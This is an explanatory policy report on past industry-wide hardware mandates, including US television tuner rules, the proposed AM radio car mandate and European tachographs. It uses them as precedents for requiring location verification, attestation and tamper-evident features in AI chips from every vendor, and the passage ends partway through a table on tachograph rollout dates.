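# Industry-wide hardware mandates as precedents for binding all AI chip vendors

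## What a hardware mandate is and why AI chips raise the question

A hardware mandate is a binding requirement, public or private, that every maker of a type of product build in a given feature or capability. Governments have imposed such mandates on television sets, telephone switches, mobile phones and lorries, and a private licensing body has done much the same for video displays. Researchers and some US legislators now want the specialised chips that train and run AI to carry security features, whichever company sells them. The earlier mandates have a long enough record to examine as precedents.

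### The parts of a mandate

A familiar example is the US requirement, in force since 1968, that new passenger cars have seat belts. It has four parts that any hardware mandate needs in some form. The first is the required feature, which is the belt. The second is the party the rule binds, which is the company that makes or imports the car rather than the driver. The third is enforcement through a *market-access condition*, a rule that bars a product from import, shipment, sale, registration, certification or connection to a network unless it has the required feature. A carmaker cannot lawfully sell new cars in the country without compliant belts. The fourth is a check that the feature works, which for a belt means pulling on its anchorages with a set force to see whether they hold.

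A seat belt that passes its pull test doesn't protect a driver who leaves it unfastened, as most American drivers did in the early 1980s. Drivers have no reason to sabotage their belts, but many mandated features serve someone other than the product's owner, such as a police force, a film studio or an export-control office. Owners may then want to remove the feature, and a laboratory test is a poor guide to how well it will resist them. Some mandates therefore come with *robustness rules*, licence or regulatory terms stating how hard a feature must be to defeat.

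Mandates also differ in how much choice they leave the maker. A *design mandate* prescribes the component or technique, such as a belt across both lap and shoulder in every front seat. A *performance mandate* prescribes a measured result and lets the maker choose the technique. For example, a rule may limit how far a test dummy's chest compresses in a crash at a given speed, whether the carmaker relies on belts, airbags or a softer steering column. Design mandates are easy to inspect but become outdated. Performance mandates leave room for better techniques, but it may be unclear whether a new one will satisfy the regulator. Lawmakers sometimes settle that doubt with a *safe harbour*, a provision that treats a maker as compliant if it follows a recognised technical standard.

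Regulators can check a product before or after it goes on sale. Under *type approval*, a public authority tests a product design and approves it before the maker may sell any units. The European Union handles new car models this way. The United States relies on *self-certification*, in which the carmaker declares that its cars meet the federal standards and puts them on sale, and the regulator later buys a few to test. Self-certification avoids the launch delay that type approval causes, but a fault may come to light only when many units are already on the road.

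### AI accelerators and their vendors

An *AI accelerator*, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. That arithmetic is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of the multiplications at once. The best-known kind is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), which descends from chips made for video games. Developers of the most advanced models connect very large numbers of these chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s. It also cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a mandate confined to them would not affect phones, laptops or washing machines.

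The *vendor* is the company that designs a chip and sells or deploys it, as distinct from the foundry that fabricates it. Several firms may work on one chip. Google, for example, is the vendor of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). It designs the architecture, Broadcom handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

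Nvidia is by far the largest AI chip vendor, supplying about three-fifths of AI computing power according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), published in November. Counting chips would be misleading because a new model can do many times the work of an old one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, therefore converts each model into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s. The table below gives each vendor's share of the computing power that five large vendors shipped in two successive quarters of 2025. The shares come from adding up the estimates in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* and those in a Voronoi chart, *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

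| Vendor | Chip line | Third quarter of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Fourth quarter of 2025 (Voronoi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | 61% | 66% |
| Google | TPU | 20% | 22% |
| Amazon | Trainium | 10% | 5% |
| AMD | Instinct | 5% | 5% |
| Huawei | Ascend | 3% | 3% |

These numbers are rough. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals span a factor of about two, and the group is least confident in its estimates for Amazon, where the two columns diverge. Volumes have also grown since. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100-equivalents, in the third quarter of 2026. That is roughly two and a half times Epoch AI's figure for Google a year earlier.

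The field behind the leaders is widening. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are all investing in their own chips, and TSMC fabricates for all five, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026) lists Microsoft and the much smaller Axelera AI among the contenders. Chinese vendors include Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon and Hygon.

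Some of these companies keep many of the chips they design. Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI attributes the lead to its in-house TPUs. A mandate that applies only to sales would miss chips that their designers never sell, which is a good reason to define vendors to include companies that deploy their own chips.

### The features proposed for AI chips

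*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), was an early statement of the idea. By April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) listed 20 mechanisms, some in the chip and some in the data centre around it. The US Chip Security Act uses the term *chip security mechanism* for a software, firmware, hardware or physical measure that helps show whether an exported AI chip has been diverted. Four kinds of feature matter most for a mandate on vendors.

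*Location verification* is a response to smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but exporters have little means of knowing where a chip goes after it ships. In the ping-based version, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. The signature identifies the chip, and the elapsed time limits how far away it can be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Congestion or deliberate delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. To fake a nearer position, someone would have to extract the key and answer from another machine. Using several servers narrows the chip's location to a region, which in many cases is enough to identify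 the country but not a street address.

*Attestation* is a signed report from the chip on its identity and the software it is running, which an outside party can check against what it expects. Much of the technology already exists. CNAS pointed out that Google uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's PC to prevent cheating. For AI, the report might cover the amount of computation in a training run, or the dataset. The developer would not have to hand over the data, provided the work took place inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated to protect what runs there from the rest of the machine.

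*Usage limits* restrict what the chip will do. Under the operating licence that CNAS proposed, a security module on the chip checks for a valid key from the manufacturer or a regulator, and the chip stops working if the key expires and nobody renews it. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar scheme as offline licensing. They also describe encrypting the links between accelerators, which would make it possible to cap how many can work together. Another option is metering, where the chip counts its operations. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that scatters small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and each drawing down an allowance as the chip computes. Ten thousand of them would use less than 1% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but Ansari still classes on-chip metering as a matter for research and development.

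All of this is of little use if the owner can remove the feature. *Tamper evidence* means that any attempt to interfere with the chip leaves a permanent mark. It is a lower standard than tamper-proofing, which makes the attempt fail. CNAS saw tamper evidence as a feasible next step, sufficient where inspectors can occasionally look at the hardware. Ansari argues, by analogy with nuclear inspections, that it is the right standard even for treaties between states. The argument is persuasive for declared data centres but weaker for smuggled chips, which inspectors would have to find before they could examine them.

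Existing commercial versions of these features usually can't withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip, and CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build versions that can. Chips from different vendors also vary far more than seat belts do. O'Gara and colleagues want mechanisms that can adapt to different chip designs and networks, which favours a performance mandate. But such a mandate would require measuring resistance to attack, which is much harder than measuring how far a crash-test dummy's chest compresses.

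### Why coverage matters

If Nvidia alone built location verification into its chips, most buyers might not care, but one who planned to move chips somewhere forbidden could buy from AMD or another vendor that left the feature out. Nvidia would lose the sale, and the buyer would still get chips to the forbidden destination. Every vendor has the same reason to wait for its rivals to move first, and a rule that binds them all on the same date removes that reason.

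How readily buyers would switch vendors is uncertain. Moving software tuned for one vendor's chips to another's can take real work. China offers some evidence that buyers can switch in large numbers, though export controls, rather than a security feature, drove much of that change. In April 2025 the US government banned exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for that market. Epoch AI estimates that shipments fell from about 362,000 in the first quarter of that year to about 17,000 in the third. By July 2026 domestic vendors had more than half of the Chinese market, according to Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect the shift to go much further. But Nvidia still dominates frontier training, according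 to Li, so switching seems to be hardest for the use that most worries the proponents of these features.

A vendor might also adopt a feature willingly if doing so opened a market. CNAS suggested that the US Commerce Department promise chip firms better access to export markets in return for specified security features. Similarly, O'Gara and colleagues argue that vendors could keep selling to third countries if reliable location reports persuaded the government not to extend export controls there. Such bargains could bring in vendors that want those markets, but would have less effect on a vendor that has no interest in the bargain or is outside the reach of US law.

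CNAS noted that the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips is currently concentrated in a small number of allied countries, so agreement among a few governments could cover nearly all of these chips. Huawei and the other Chinese vendors are the exception. Ansari argues that this concentration is ending, and cites an estimate that the features would take four years after development to be in wide enough use.

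Even a rule that binds every vendor applies only to new products. The *installed base*, meaning all units in use, includes those made before the mandate, and in some industries it takes decades to turn over. AI chips are unusual because their total computing capacity is growing so quickly, by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 according to Epoch AI's estimate. If that pace held and nobody retired a chip, chips more than two years old would account for about 9% of capacity (1/3.3²), and those more than four years old for under 1%. But a buyer who needed only a few thousand old chips might well find them second-hand.

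The history of earlier mandates can show what made every maker comply, including those that stood to gain by holding out, and whether the feature achieved its purpose once it was in every product. The cases below appear in the order they began, starting with American television tuners in 1962, and each account runs to the present.

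## UHF and digital tuners in televisions, from 1962

In 1962 the US Congress gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, the power to decide which channels every new television must be able to receive. The FCC used that power in the 1960s to require ultra-high-frequency (UHF) tuners in all new sets, and forty years later to require digital tuners. Very few people were buying either feature when the FCC made it compulsory.

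### Why few sets received UHF

American television began on the very-high-frequency (VHF) band, which had room for only 12 channels. In 1952 the FCC opened 70 more on the ultra-high-frequency (UHF) band and published a table of the channels available in each city. UHF accounted for 1,433 of the table's 2,002 station assignments, so the FCC evidently expected most of the industry's growth to be on UHF. Instead, according to the economist Douglas Webbink's *The Impact of UHF Promotion* (1970), the number of commercial UHF stations fell from 121 in 1954 to 75 in 1960, while the number of commercial VHF stations rose from 233 to 440.

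Stations depended on advertising, and UHF stations earned little from it because most sets could not pick up UHF and so they had few viewers. The national networks preferred to place their programmes with VHF stations, which left UHF stations with less popular programmes. With so little to watch on UHF, few buyers would pay extra for a set with a UHF tuner, and fewer than 10% of the sets sold from 1959 to 1961 had one. A manufacturer that put the tuner in every set would have had to charge more than its rivals for something most buyers did not want.

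The FCC first tried to break the deadlock by regulating broadcasters, through a policy called *deintermixture*. It planned to make some cities all-UHF, so that viewers there would have to buy UHF equipment or go without television. Viewers objected to the expense and feared weaker pictures. Owners of VHF stations would have had to scrap their transmitters and antennas. Members of Congress from the affected cities took their side. One commissioner, Robert E. Lee, wanted to move every station in the country to UHF, but Congress did not consider the idea very seriously because of the cost.

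The All-Channel Receiver Act was in effect a bargain made at the expense of television makers and buyers. Congress gave the FCC authority over receivers, and the FCC agreed to suspend deintermixture. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, later noted in *Electronic Industries Association Consumer Electronics Group v. Federal Communications Commission* (1980) that Congress had passed the Act partly to prevent further deintermixture. VHF broadcasters kept their channels, and UHF broadcasters could look forward to an audience. Manufacturers had to fit the UHF tuner, which the FCC expected to add about $25 to the price of a television, and buyers had to pay for it.

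### What the Act required

President Kennedy signed the Act on 10 July 1962. Under 47 U.S.C. 303(s), the FCC can require that televisions be capable of "adequately receiving" every frequency it has allocated to television broadcasting. Section 330 makes compliance a condition of market access by forbidding anyone to import a non-compliant set, or ship one across state lines, for sale to the public. The FCC used this authority to issue a rule in November 1962, which applied to all sets shipped in interstate commerce after 30 April 1964. All manufacturers therefore had the same deadline and about 17 months to prepare.

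The word "adequately" was a late compromise. The original bill would have let the FCC set "minimum performance standards" for televisions. A witness from RCA, a leading set maker, warned that this could lead to regulation of receiver design far beyond the tuner, and one congressman wanted to be sure the FCC could not require colour or a particular speaker size. The House of Representatives removed the phrase and asked only that sets be capable of receiving all channels.

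The FCC's chairman, Newton Minow, thought the House version of the bill was too weak. He wrote to the Senate in May 1962 that few buyers would care at first how well the UHF tuner worked, so a few manufacturers might fit a token one and undercut their more conscientious rivals on price. Such a set would comply with the law but need an extremely strong signal to show a watchable picture. Minow asked for authority over just two characteristics of a receiver and promised to set limits close to the average for UHF sets already on sale. The Senate relied on that promise when it added the word "adequately" to the bill.

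The characteristic that ended up in court was the *noise figure*, which measures how much interference, or "snow", the tuner's own circuits add to the picture. It compares the total noise power at the receiver's output with the part that comes from ordinary thermal noise in the antenna:

noise figure in decibels (dB) = 10 × log₁₀ (total noise ÷ thermal noise)

A tuner with a noise figure of 3 dB doubles the noise. The FCC's first limit for UHF tuners was 18 dB, which allowed them to multiply the noise by about 63. VHF tuners of the late 1970s reached 6 to 8 dB, multiplying the noise by four to six. Cutting the noise figure by 6 dB improved reception as much as quadrupling the transmitter's power, so broadcasters had good reason to care about tuner quality.

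The FCC tightened its rules several times. In 1970 it required UHF tuners that clicked into place at each channel, as VHF tuners did, and in 1976 it required a UHF antenna on any set that came with a VHF one. Unlike these design mandates, the FCC's limit on tuner noise was a performance mandate. In 1975 a group of UHF broadcasters petitioned for a much stricter noise limit, arguing that American manufacturers competed on price and had fallen behind European ones. In 1978 the FCC ordered a limit of 14 dB for all sets by October 1981 and 12 dB by October 1984.

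The FCC admitted that meeting the 12 dB limit would take "significant new engineering work". One of its engineers told the commissioners that they would "have to pull some rabbits out of the hat" to meet it. The manufacturers' association challenged the limit, and the D.C. Circuit struck it down. The judges held that the FCC could tighten its standards as technology improved, but could not demand performance that existing technology could not deliver. They relied on the phrase that the House had deleted and on Minow's promise.

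Judge Patricia Wald dissented, pointing out that some sets from American production lines already met the 12 dB limit and that some European models met it routinely. UHF tuners had improved much less than the rest of electronics in the 16 years since the first limit, and on the majority's reading the FCC could do little but wait for the industry. Her evidence shows that 12 dB was possible, but a legal limit has to hold for nearly every unit. Under the FCC (2005) rules, a model complied if 97.5% of its units stayed within the limit. Compliance relied on a form of self-certification, in which the manufacturer measured a sample and kept a statement of its reasoning on file.

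Those rules still set the limit at 14 dB, a quarter century after the case. Many manufacturers seem to have beaten that limit without being required to. Commissioner James Quello, in an undated statement supporting a 12 dB limit, wrote that companies making 80% of sets already met it and that a rule would keep them from slipping back. The 1980 ruling is also relevant to AI chips because some features proposed for them need years of development. A regulator with authority like the FCC's could require those features only once vendors knew how to build them.

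### Whether the law revived UHF

Webbink collected figures on how fast the tuners reached homes and what happened to the stations. The station counts below are for the start of each January.

| Year | Television homes with a UHF set | Commercial UHF stations | Commercial VHF stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 7.3% | 91 | 466 |
| 1964 | 9.6% | 88 | 476 |
| 1965 | 15.8% | 88 | 481 |
| 1966 | 27.6% | 99 | 486 |
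| 1967 | 42.1% | 118 | 492 |
| 1969 | 54.9% | 168 | 506 |
| 1970 | – | 182 | 508 |

Five years after the deadline, 45% of homes with a television still had none that could receive UHF, because the rule applied only to new televisions. Even so, the number of commercial UHF stations more than doubled between 1964 and 1970, after a decade of decline and stagnation.

Webbink doubted that the Act deserved much of the credit, because VHF channels were running out over the same years. The FCC's 1966 plan allowed 551 commercial VHF stations, and 508 were on the air by January 1970, so new stations increasingly had to use UHF. Non-commercial educational stations on UHF also multiplied, from 32 in 1964 to 105 in 1970, but they had been growing faster than their VHF counterparts since 1959. More than half of the money to build educational stations came from a federal grant programme.

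Larger potential audiences did not bring reliable profits either. The share of UHF stations reporting a profit rose from 57.3% in 1962 to 65.5% in 1965, then fell to 44.9% in 1968. The fall is weaker evidence against the Act than it appears, because many UHF stations were new by 1968 and, as Webbink acknowledged, new stations usually lose money for their first one to three years. The number of profitable stations hardly changed, from 55 in 1965 to 53 in 1968. But the court in *Malrite of New York v. Federal Communications Commission*, drawing on financial data for 1978, still described UHF stations as the least profitable part of the television industry.

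Congress had also hoped for more varied and more local programmes, but Webbink found almost no effect on either. The 56 commercial stations in one survey averaged about 16 hours of local programmes a week, which barely changed from 1962 to 1967. An attempt at a fourth national network failed in 1967 because it lacked stations and advertising.

Webbink's estimate of the cost was deliberately cautious. Witnesses had told Congress that a UHF tuner would add $15 to $30 to the price of a set. Webbink assumed $10, and assumed that nine in ten buyers would otherwise have chosen a set without one. On those assumptions, buyers paid between $85 million and $110 million a year from 1964 to 1968. He put the total at $550 million or more, though his yearly figures add up to at most $550 million. Over the same period, the number of commercial and educational UHF stations rose by 91. Buyers therefore spent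 about $6 million for each additional station, while a small black-and-white station cost about $300,000 to build and another $300,000 a year to run.

Webbink argued that direct subsidies would have achieved more at a lower cost to society. He said a tax-funded grant of $300,000 to every new UHF station would have put far more stations on the air for the same money, and people who wanted a UHF tuner could still have bought one. The $550 million would have covered more than 1,800 such grants, while the FCC's 1966 plan had room for only 1,098 UHF stations.

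The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Act. It assigns the whole cost of the tuners to stations that opened within about four years, although the sets would last longer and more stations were on the way. A grant would also have paid for a transmitter without supplying viewers, and lack of viewers had closed so many stations in the 1950s. Webbink is more persuasive on who paid. People who lived beyond the reach of any UHF station had to buy a tuner they could not use. He also objected that the FCC was restricting cable television, which could carry far more channels, partly to protect UHF. He complained that Congress had never considered that it might be better not to help UHF stations at all, and he called for the Act's repeal.

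### The digital tuner order

Digital broadcasting produced a similar deadlock at the end of the century. A digital signal can carry up to four programmes in the space of one analogue channel, and it lets the FCC pack stations closer together and release frequencies for other uses. Congress aimed to end analogue broadcasts by the end of 2006, but stations could get an extension in any market where 15% or more of television households could not receive digital signals. The FCC at first expected buyers to switch on their own. In 2001 they bought only about 200,000 digital tuners, enough for 0.2% of the country's 105 million television households.

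In August 2002 the FCC used the 1962 Act to require a digital tuner in new televisions. The rule applied first to large sets, whose buyers would notice the extra cost least, and then to progressively smaller ones. In 2005 the FCC brought some of the deadlines forward and extended the rule to the smallest sets, according to a notice in the Federal Register.

| Product | Schedule in the 2002 order | Schedule after the 2005 changes |
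|---|---|---|
| Sets of 36 inches or more | Half by 1 July 2004, all by 1 July 2005 | No change |
| Sets of 25 to 36 inches | Half by 1 July 2005, all by 1 July 2006 | All by 1 March 2006 |
| Sets of 13 to 24 inches, video recorders and similar devices | All by 1 July 2007 | All by 1 March 2007 |
| Sets under 13 inches | Exempt | All by 1 March 2007 |

The FCC had wanted the last step to take effect by the end of 2006. Manufacturers persuaded it that the tuners for small sets were a different product from those in large ones and would not be ready by then. The FCC reasoned that if it pressed too hard, some companies might sell poor sets, leave the market or remove broadcast reception from their sets. The mandate covered even the smallest portables because most had no socket for an external digital receiver and would be useless once analogue broadcasts stopped. Mobile phones were exempt unless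 they could receive programmes on the broadcast television channels.

The Consumer Electronics Association, which represented manufacturers, went to court and lost. Judge John Roberts, later Chief Justice, wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Consumer Electronics Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2003). The association argued that Congress had been thinking only of UHF in 1962. Roberts accepted that UHF was the immediate concern, but the Act covers "all frequencies" allocated to television, and the court saw no reason to read such broad wording narrowly. The judges reviewed the FCC's interpretation under *Chevron*, the doctrine of deferring to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, but they relied mainly on the Act's text.

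The association also pointed out that shops already stocked 40 models of digital receiver, so there was no shortage. The court replied that the problem was the public's reluctance to buy them. People would not buy digital equipment until there were digital programmes to watch, which broadcasters would not invest in without viewers.

A harder objection was that 85% of households got their television by cable or satellite and would pay for a tuner they might never use. The court answered that the Act rests on the premise that the FCC may make consumers pay for features they do not want. It added that mass production would lower the price of tuners for everyone. People who objected could also buy a monitor, a screen with no broadcast tuner, because the Act applies only to equipment that receives broadcasts. Manufacturers could therefore lawfully avoid the mandate, but only by leaving out the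 analogue tuner too.

Manufacturers and broadcasters estimated the initial cost at $169 to $250 a set, but forecasts for 2007 differed widely. Consultants to the broadcasters predicted $16, three manufacturers predicted $50 to $75, and the association expected no drop from its own estimate of $200. The FCC settled on $50 to $75. The court called the FCC's analysis "hardly a model of thorough consideration" but let it stand, because the price of a new technology is hard to predict and the association had offered no evidence for its own forecast.

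The two rulings are consistent, because in 2003 the FCC was requiring tuners that companies already sold, while in 1980 it had asked for performance that they had not yet achieved across their production. Both cases concerned reception, and in 2005 the same court refused to let the FCC control what a television did with a programme after receiving it.

The tuner rule governed imports and interstate shipments, so shops could keep selling analogue-only sets already in stock. In 2007 the FCC required them to display a warning beside such sets. In 2008 it proposed fines against several large chains, including Sears, Wal-Mart and Circuit City, for failing to do so.

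Congress later postponed the end of analogue broadcasting, and full-power stations ended their analogue signals in June 2009. By then every new television had been subject to the digital rule for more than two years, but many homes still relied on older sets. The government supplemented the mandate by offering households $40 coupons towards converter boxes for those sets. It is hard to say how much the tuner mandate contributed to the transition, because Congress had also fixed a date for the end of analogue service, which gave viewers a strong reason to switch.

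### New tuner disputes in 2026

Broadcasters now want to move to another standard, ATSC 3.0, marketed as NextGen TV, which the digital tuners of the 2000s cannot decode. In October 2025 the FCC proposed letting stations decide when to stop broadcasting in the older format. It also asked for comments on whether to require ATSC 3.0 tuners, according to the legal blog CommLawCenter, and on whether encrypting the new signals could restrict access to free broadcasts. But the proposals contained neither a tuner mandate nor a firm cutoff date, according to TV Tech's *FCC Sets Deadlines for Comments on New NextGen TV Proposals*.

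The Consumer Technology Association (2026), successor to the group that lost in 2003, told the FCC in January that a mandate was unnecessary and would conflict with the administration's preference for deregulation. In March, members of Congress sent the FCC a letter urging it to complete the transition (Office of Rep. Wied, 2026).

The matter was still open in late September, when Edward Czarnecki, a board member of the body that maintains the standard, filed an analysis in a personal capacity. He used game theory to model how the choices of broadcasters, manufacturers and consumers depend on one another. According to Winslow (2026), in *Edward Czarnecki Uses Game Theory to Assess ATSC 3.0 Transition Policies*, he concluded that a transition with no target date was the policy least able to solve their coordination problem. Czarnecki has an interest in the standard's success, but the history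 of UHF and of digital television before 2002 supports him on this point.

In radio, the established broadcasters are asking for a mandate. Carmakers have dropped AM reception from some new models, especially electric ones. The AM Radio for Every Vehicle Act would direct the Department of Transportation to make it standard in all new passenger vehicles, at no extra charge. Most carmakers would have two to three years to comply and would need to label vehicles without AM radio in the meantime, according to AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans that supports the bill. In AARP's survey of people aged 50 and over, 79% favoured the requirement, although only about a third actively listened to AM.

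Supporters emphasise emergencies, when mobile networks may fail and an AM signal can still cover a large area. Their case differs from the one for UHF tuners because AM already has stations and listeners, and the bill would preserve a feature that cars have long had. Ironically, as Webbink noted with dismay, FM broadcasters in 1969 were asking for a law to put FM into every radio so that they could compete with AM.

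The bill has wide support in Congress. In May 2026 a House committee voted 48 to 1 for a larger vehicle bill that included it, according to The Desk's *Bill forcing AM radio tuners in cars gets second wind* (2026). Radio Ink's *AM Act Folded Into Larger Transportation Bill, Widening Vote Path* (2026) reported that carmakers and the Consumer Technology Association had already spent millions of dollars that year lobbying against the AM bill. On 15 September the House passed the AM bill on its own and sent it to the Senate, where the midterm election recess left little time for a vote, according to Coats's *US House Passes AM Radio For Every Vehicle Act* (2026).

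The two chambers would also have to agree on when the requirement expires, which is after eight years in the House version and ten in the Senate's. Three senators had already blocked the quickest route by refusing unanimous consent, according to Radio Ink's *NAB Outlines 2026 Road Ahead for AM Radio Legislation* (2025). Supporters then had to find time for a full debate or attach the measure to a larger bill.

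## Recording devices in commercial vehicles, from 1970

A lorry's recorder gives inspectors evidence when a driver works longer than the law allows. Hauliers and drivers can often earn more by exceeding the limits, so some have a reason to defeat the device, whereas a viewer with no interest in UHF could ignore the tuner. The owner of an AI chip that reported its location or workload might also have a reason to defeat the reporting, so recorders are the closest of the earlier mandates to the security features proposed for AI chips.

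European authorities test and approve the recorder used there, the *tachograph*, before anyone may sell it. In the United States, vendors of the *electronic logging device* (ELD) certify their own products.

### The European tachograph

In 1969 the European Economic Community set common limits on driving hours. Drivers recorded their hours by hand in a control book. The Commission, the Community's executive, wanted tachographs to gradually replace these books from 1971. France pressed for log sheets instead, allegedly because French development of tachographs was lagging, according to Commercial Motor's *EEC argument on tachographs*.

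In July 1970, the member states agreed to require tachographs in commercial vehicles through the Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC) No 1463/70* (1970). The device had to record distance, speed, driving time, other work, and breaks and daily rest. A clock turned a paper disc under styluses that drew a continuous trace. Tachographs became compulsory on 1 January 1975 for new vehicles and any vehicle carrying dangerous goods, and on 1 January 1978 for most others. The Council allowed more than four years before the first deadline because manufacturers had to develop the equipment and member states had to set up services to install, repair and test it.

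The Council wanted a tachograph design that would "minimise any possibility of fraudulent use". Opening the case left a mark on the paper record. The Council also set rules for manufacturers, workshops, employers and crews. A manufacturer needed type approval from one member state, which had to be able to check that production units matched the approved prototype. The other states then had to accept the approval. Only approved workshops could install or repair a tachograph, and each put its own registered mark on the seals. Employers and crews were responsible for keeping the seals intact. Employers had to keep the records for at least a year, and drivers normally had to carry the last 14 days of records for inspection.

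These measures made tampering detectable but did not prevent it, so the system depended on regular inspections, which are easier to do for lorries on public roads than for chips in a private building abroad.

### Britain's refusal

Britain accepted the regulation when it joined the Community in 1973 but did not make tachographs compulsory. In 1976 the government told the Commission that it could not comply for social, technical and economic reasons, according to Commercial Motor (1976). Owners objected to the cost, and drivers objected to being monitored. Parliament allowed voluntary use in 1977. In April 1978 the transport secretary, William Rodgers, said there seemed "no good reason why tachographs should be used domestically", according to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament.

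The European Commission took Britain to court and won. In *Commission v United Kingdom*, decided on 7 February 1979, the European Court of Justice held that a regulation binds every member state in full. Britain could not choose which parts to apply, and practical difficulties at home did not justify failing to comply.

Few British hauliers had taken up the voluntary option. A month after the judgment, a junior minister, Baroness Stedman, told the House of Lords that the regulation would affect about 500,000 British vehicles. About 100,000 of them were believed to have a tachograph already, but only about 10,000 were using it, according to Hansard (1979). Most of those 10,000 travelled to other Community countries, where the law required it. Stedman acknowledged that both employers and unions opposed making tachographs compulsory.

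Rodgers announced that the government had "reluctantly" accepted the ruling (Hansard, 1979). When an MP asked what sanctions Britain would face for not complying, Rodgers answered only, "There are no formal sanctions" (Hansard, 1979). Commercial Motor pointed out that the Commission could take Britain back to court, but the court had no power to fine a member state until 1993. Britain complied anyway. *The Passenger and Goods Vehicles (Recording Equipment) Regulations 1979* (1979) took effect in January 1980, and tachographs were compulsory by the end of 1981. Britain had much to lose from defying a court whose rulings also protected its own trade. A government without that protection would have less reason to comply.

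### The digital tachograph and its security chain

Paper records could still be forged. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 3821/85* (1985) replaced the original rules, and later amendments introduced a digital tachograph. It became compulsory in new vehicles in May 2006, after the industry missed an August 2004 deadline because approved equipment was not ready.

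A digital tachograph's record passes through several stages, each with its own protection:

- **Motion sensor.** A sealed sensor on the gearbox detects movement and sends encrypted data to the recorder in the cab. An approved workshop pairs the two, giving them a shared secret key that lets the recorder recognise its own sensor.
- **Recorder.** The unit stores about a year of data. When an inspector or haulier downloads a file, the recorder adds a digital signature that will no longer match if anyone alters the file.
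- **Cards.** Each driver has a personal smart card that holds at least 28 days of activity. A workshop card, protected by a PIN, allows calibration, and a control card lets inspectors read the data. Hauliers have a company card for downloading and protecting their own records.
- **Certificates.** A European root authority certifies an authority in each country, which in turn certifies recorders and cards. A recorder and a card check each other's certificates before exchanging data, so a forged card without a valid certificate will not work.

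Attestation of AI chips would use secret keys, signatures and certificates in much the same way as the tachograph, which shows that competing manufacturers can build such a system to a common specification and that dozens of national authorities can run it.

To get type approval for a new digital tachograph, a manufacturer needs three certificates, covering function, interoperability with other makers' equipment, and security. For the security certificate, an independent laboratory attacks the product under the *Common Criteria*, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The evaluators rate each possible attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it would take. The current tachograph rules require resistance to attackers with "high attack potential", which corresponds to the highest of the standard's five levels of vulnerability analysis.

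This partly solves the problem of measuring resistance to attack. A regulator can set a required level of resistance without prescribing every circuit, and a laboratory can test a product against it. But the result reflects the attacks known to the evaluators at the time, so a product that passes may become vulnerable later.

Approved workshops inspect each tachograph at least every two years, checking its seals and calibration. Hauliers pay the workshops, which creates a conflict of interest, so national authorities must audit the workshops and visit at least a tenth of them unannounced each year. Member states must also check at least 3% of drivers' working days, with at least 30% of those checks at the roadside and at least half at company premises.

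### Tampering and the smart tachograph

A valid signature shows that a record came from a genuine recorder, but not that the recorder received a true measurement, so the sensor remained an attractive target for tampering. From October 2012, new recorders had to compare the sensor's data with an independent source of motion data and log any conflict. An AI chip could likewise sign a report based on false information about its surroundings or workload.

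It is hard to say how common tampering is. Inspectors tend to stop vehicles that look suspicious, so the share of tampered devices they find is likely to exceed the share on the road, but they also miss the most effective tampering. The successive redesigns are clearer evidence that the problem persisted. In the text of what became Regulation 165/2014, the Council of the European Union stated that experience had shown a need to improve "certain technical elements and control procedures".

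That regulation introduced the *smart tachograph*, compulsory in new vehicles from June 2019. It uses satellite navigation to record the vehicle's position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of accumulated driving. It also has a short-range radio that lets inspectors query a passing lorry for signs of tampering, such as conflicting motion data or an attempted security breach. The law does not allow automatic fines based on these transmissions. An inspector still has to stop and check the vehicle, but the transmissions help inspectors decide which vehicles to stop.

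A second version adds automatic recording of border crossings. It can also authenticate signals from Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, which makes it harder to fake a position. *Tachograph Forum organized by European Commission, DG MOVE* (2026), from the fleet-services company Eurowag, reports that newly registered vehicles have needed the final version, with this authentication, only since 24 December 2025. That was more than two years after the second version first became compulsory.

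### Replacing recorders already on the road

American television buyers could keep sets made before the tuner mandates, but European law required many owners to fit tachographs to existing vehicles and, recently, to replace old models. The table shows when each generation became compulsory. Its dates for replacing older models with the second version come from EU Reporter.

| Generation | New vehicles | Vehicles already in use |
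|---|---|---|
| Analogue | 1 January 1975 | 1 January 1978 for most; 1975 for dangerous goods |
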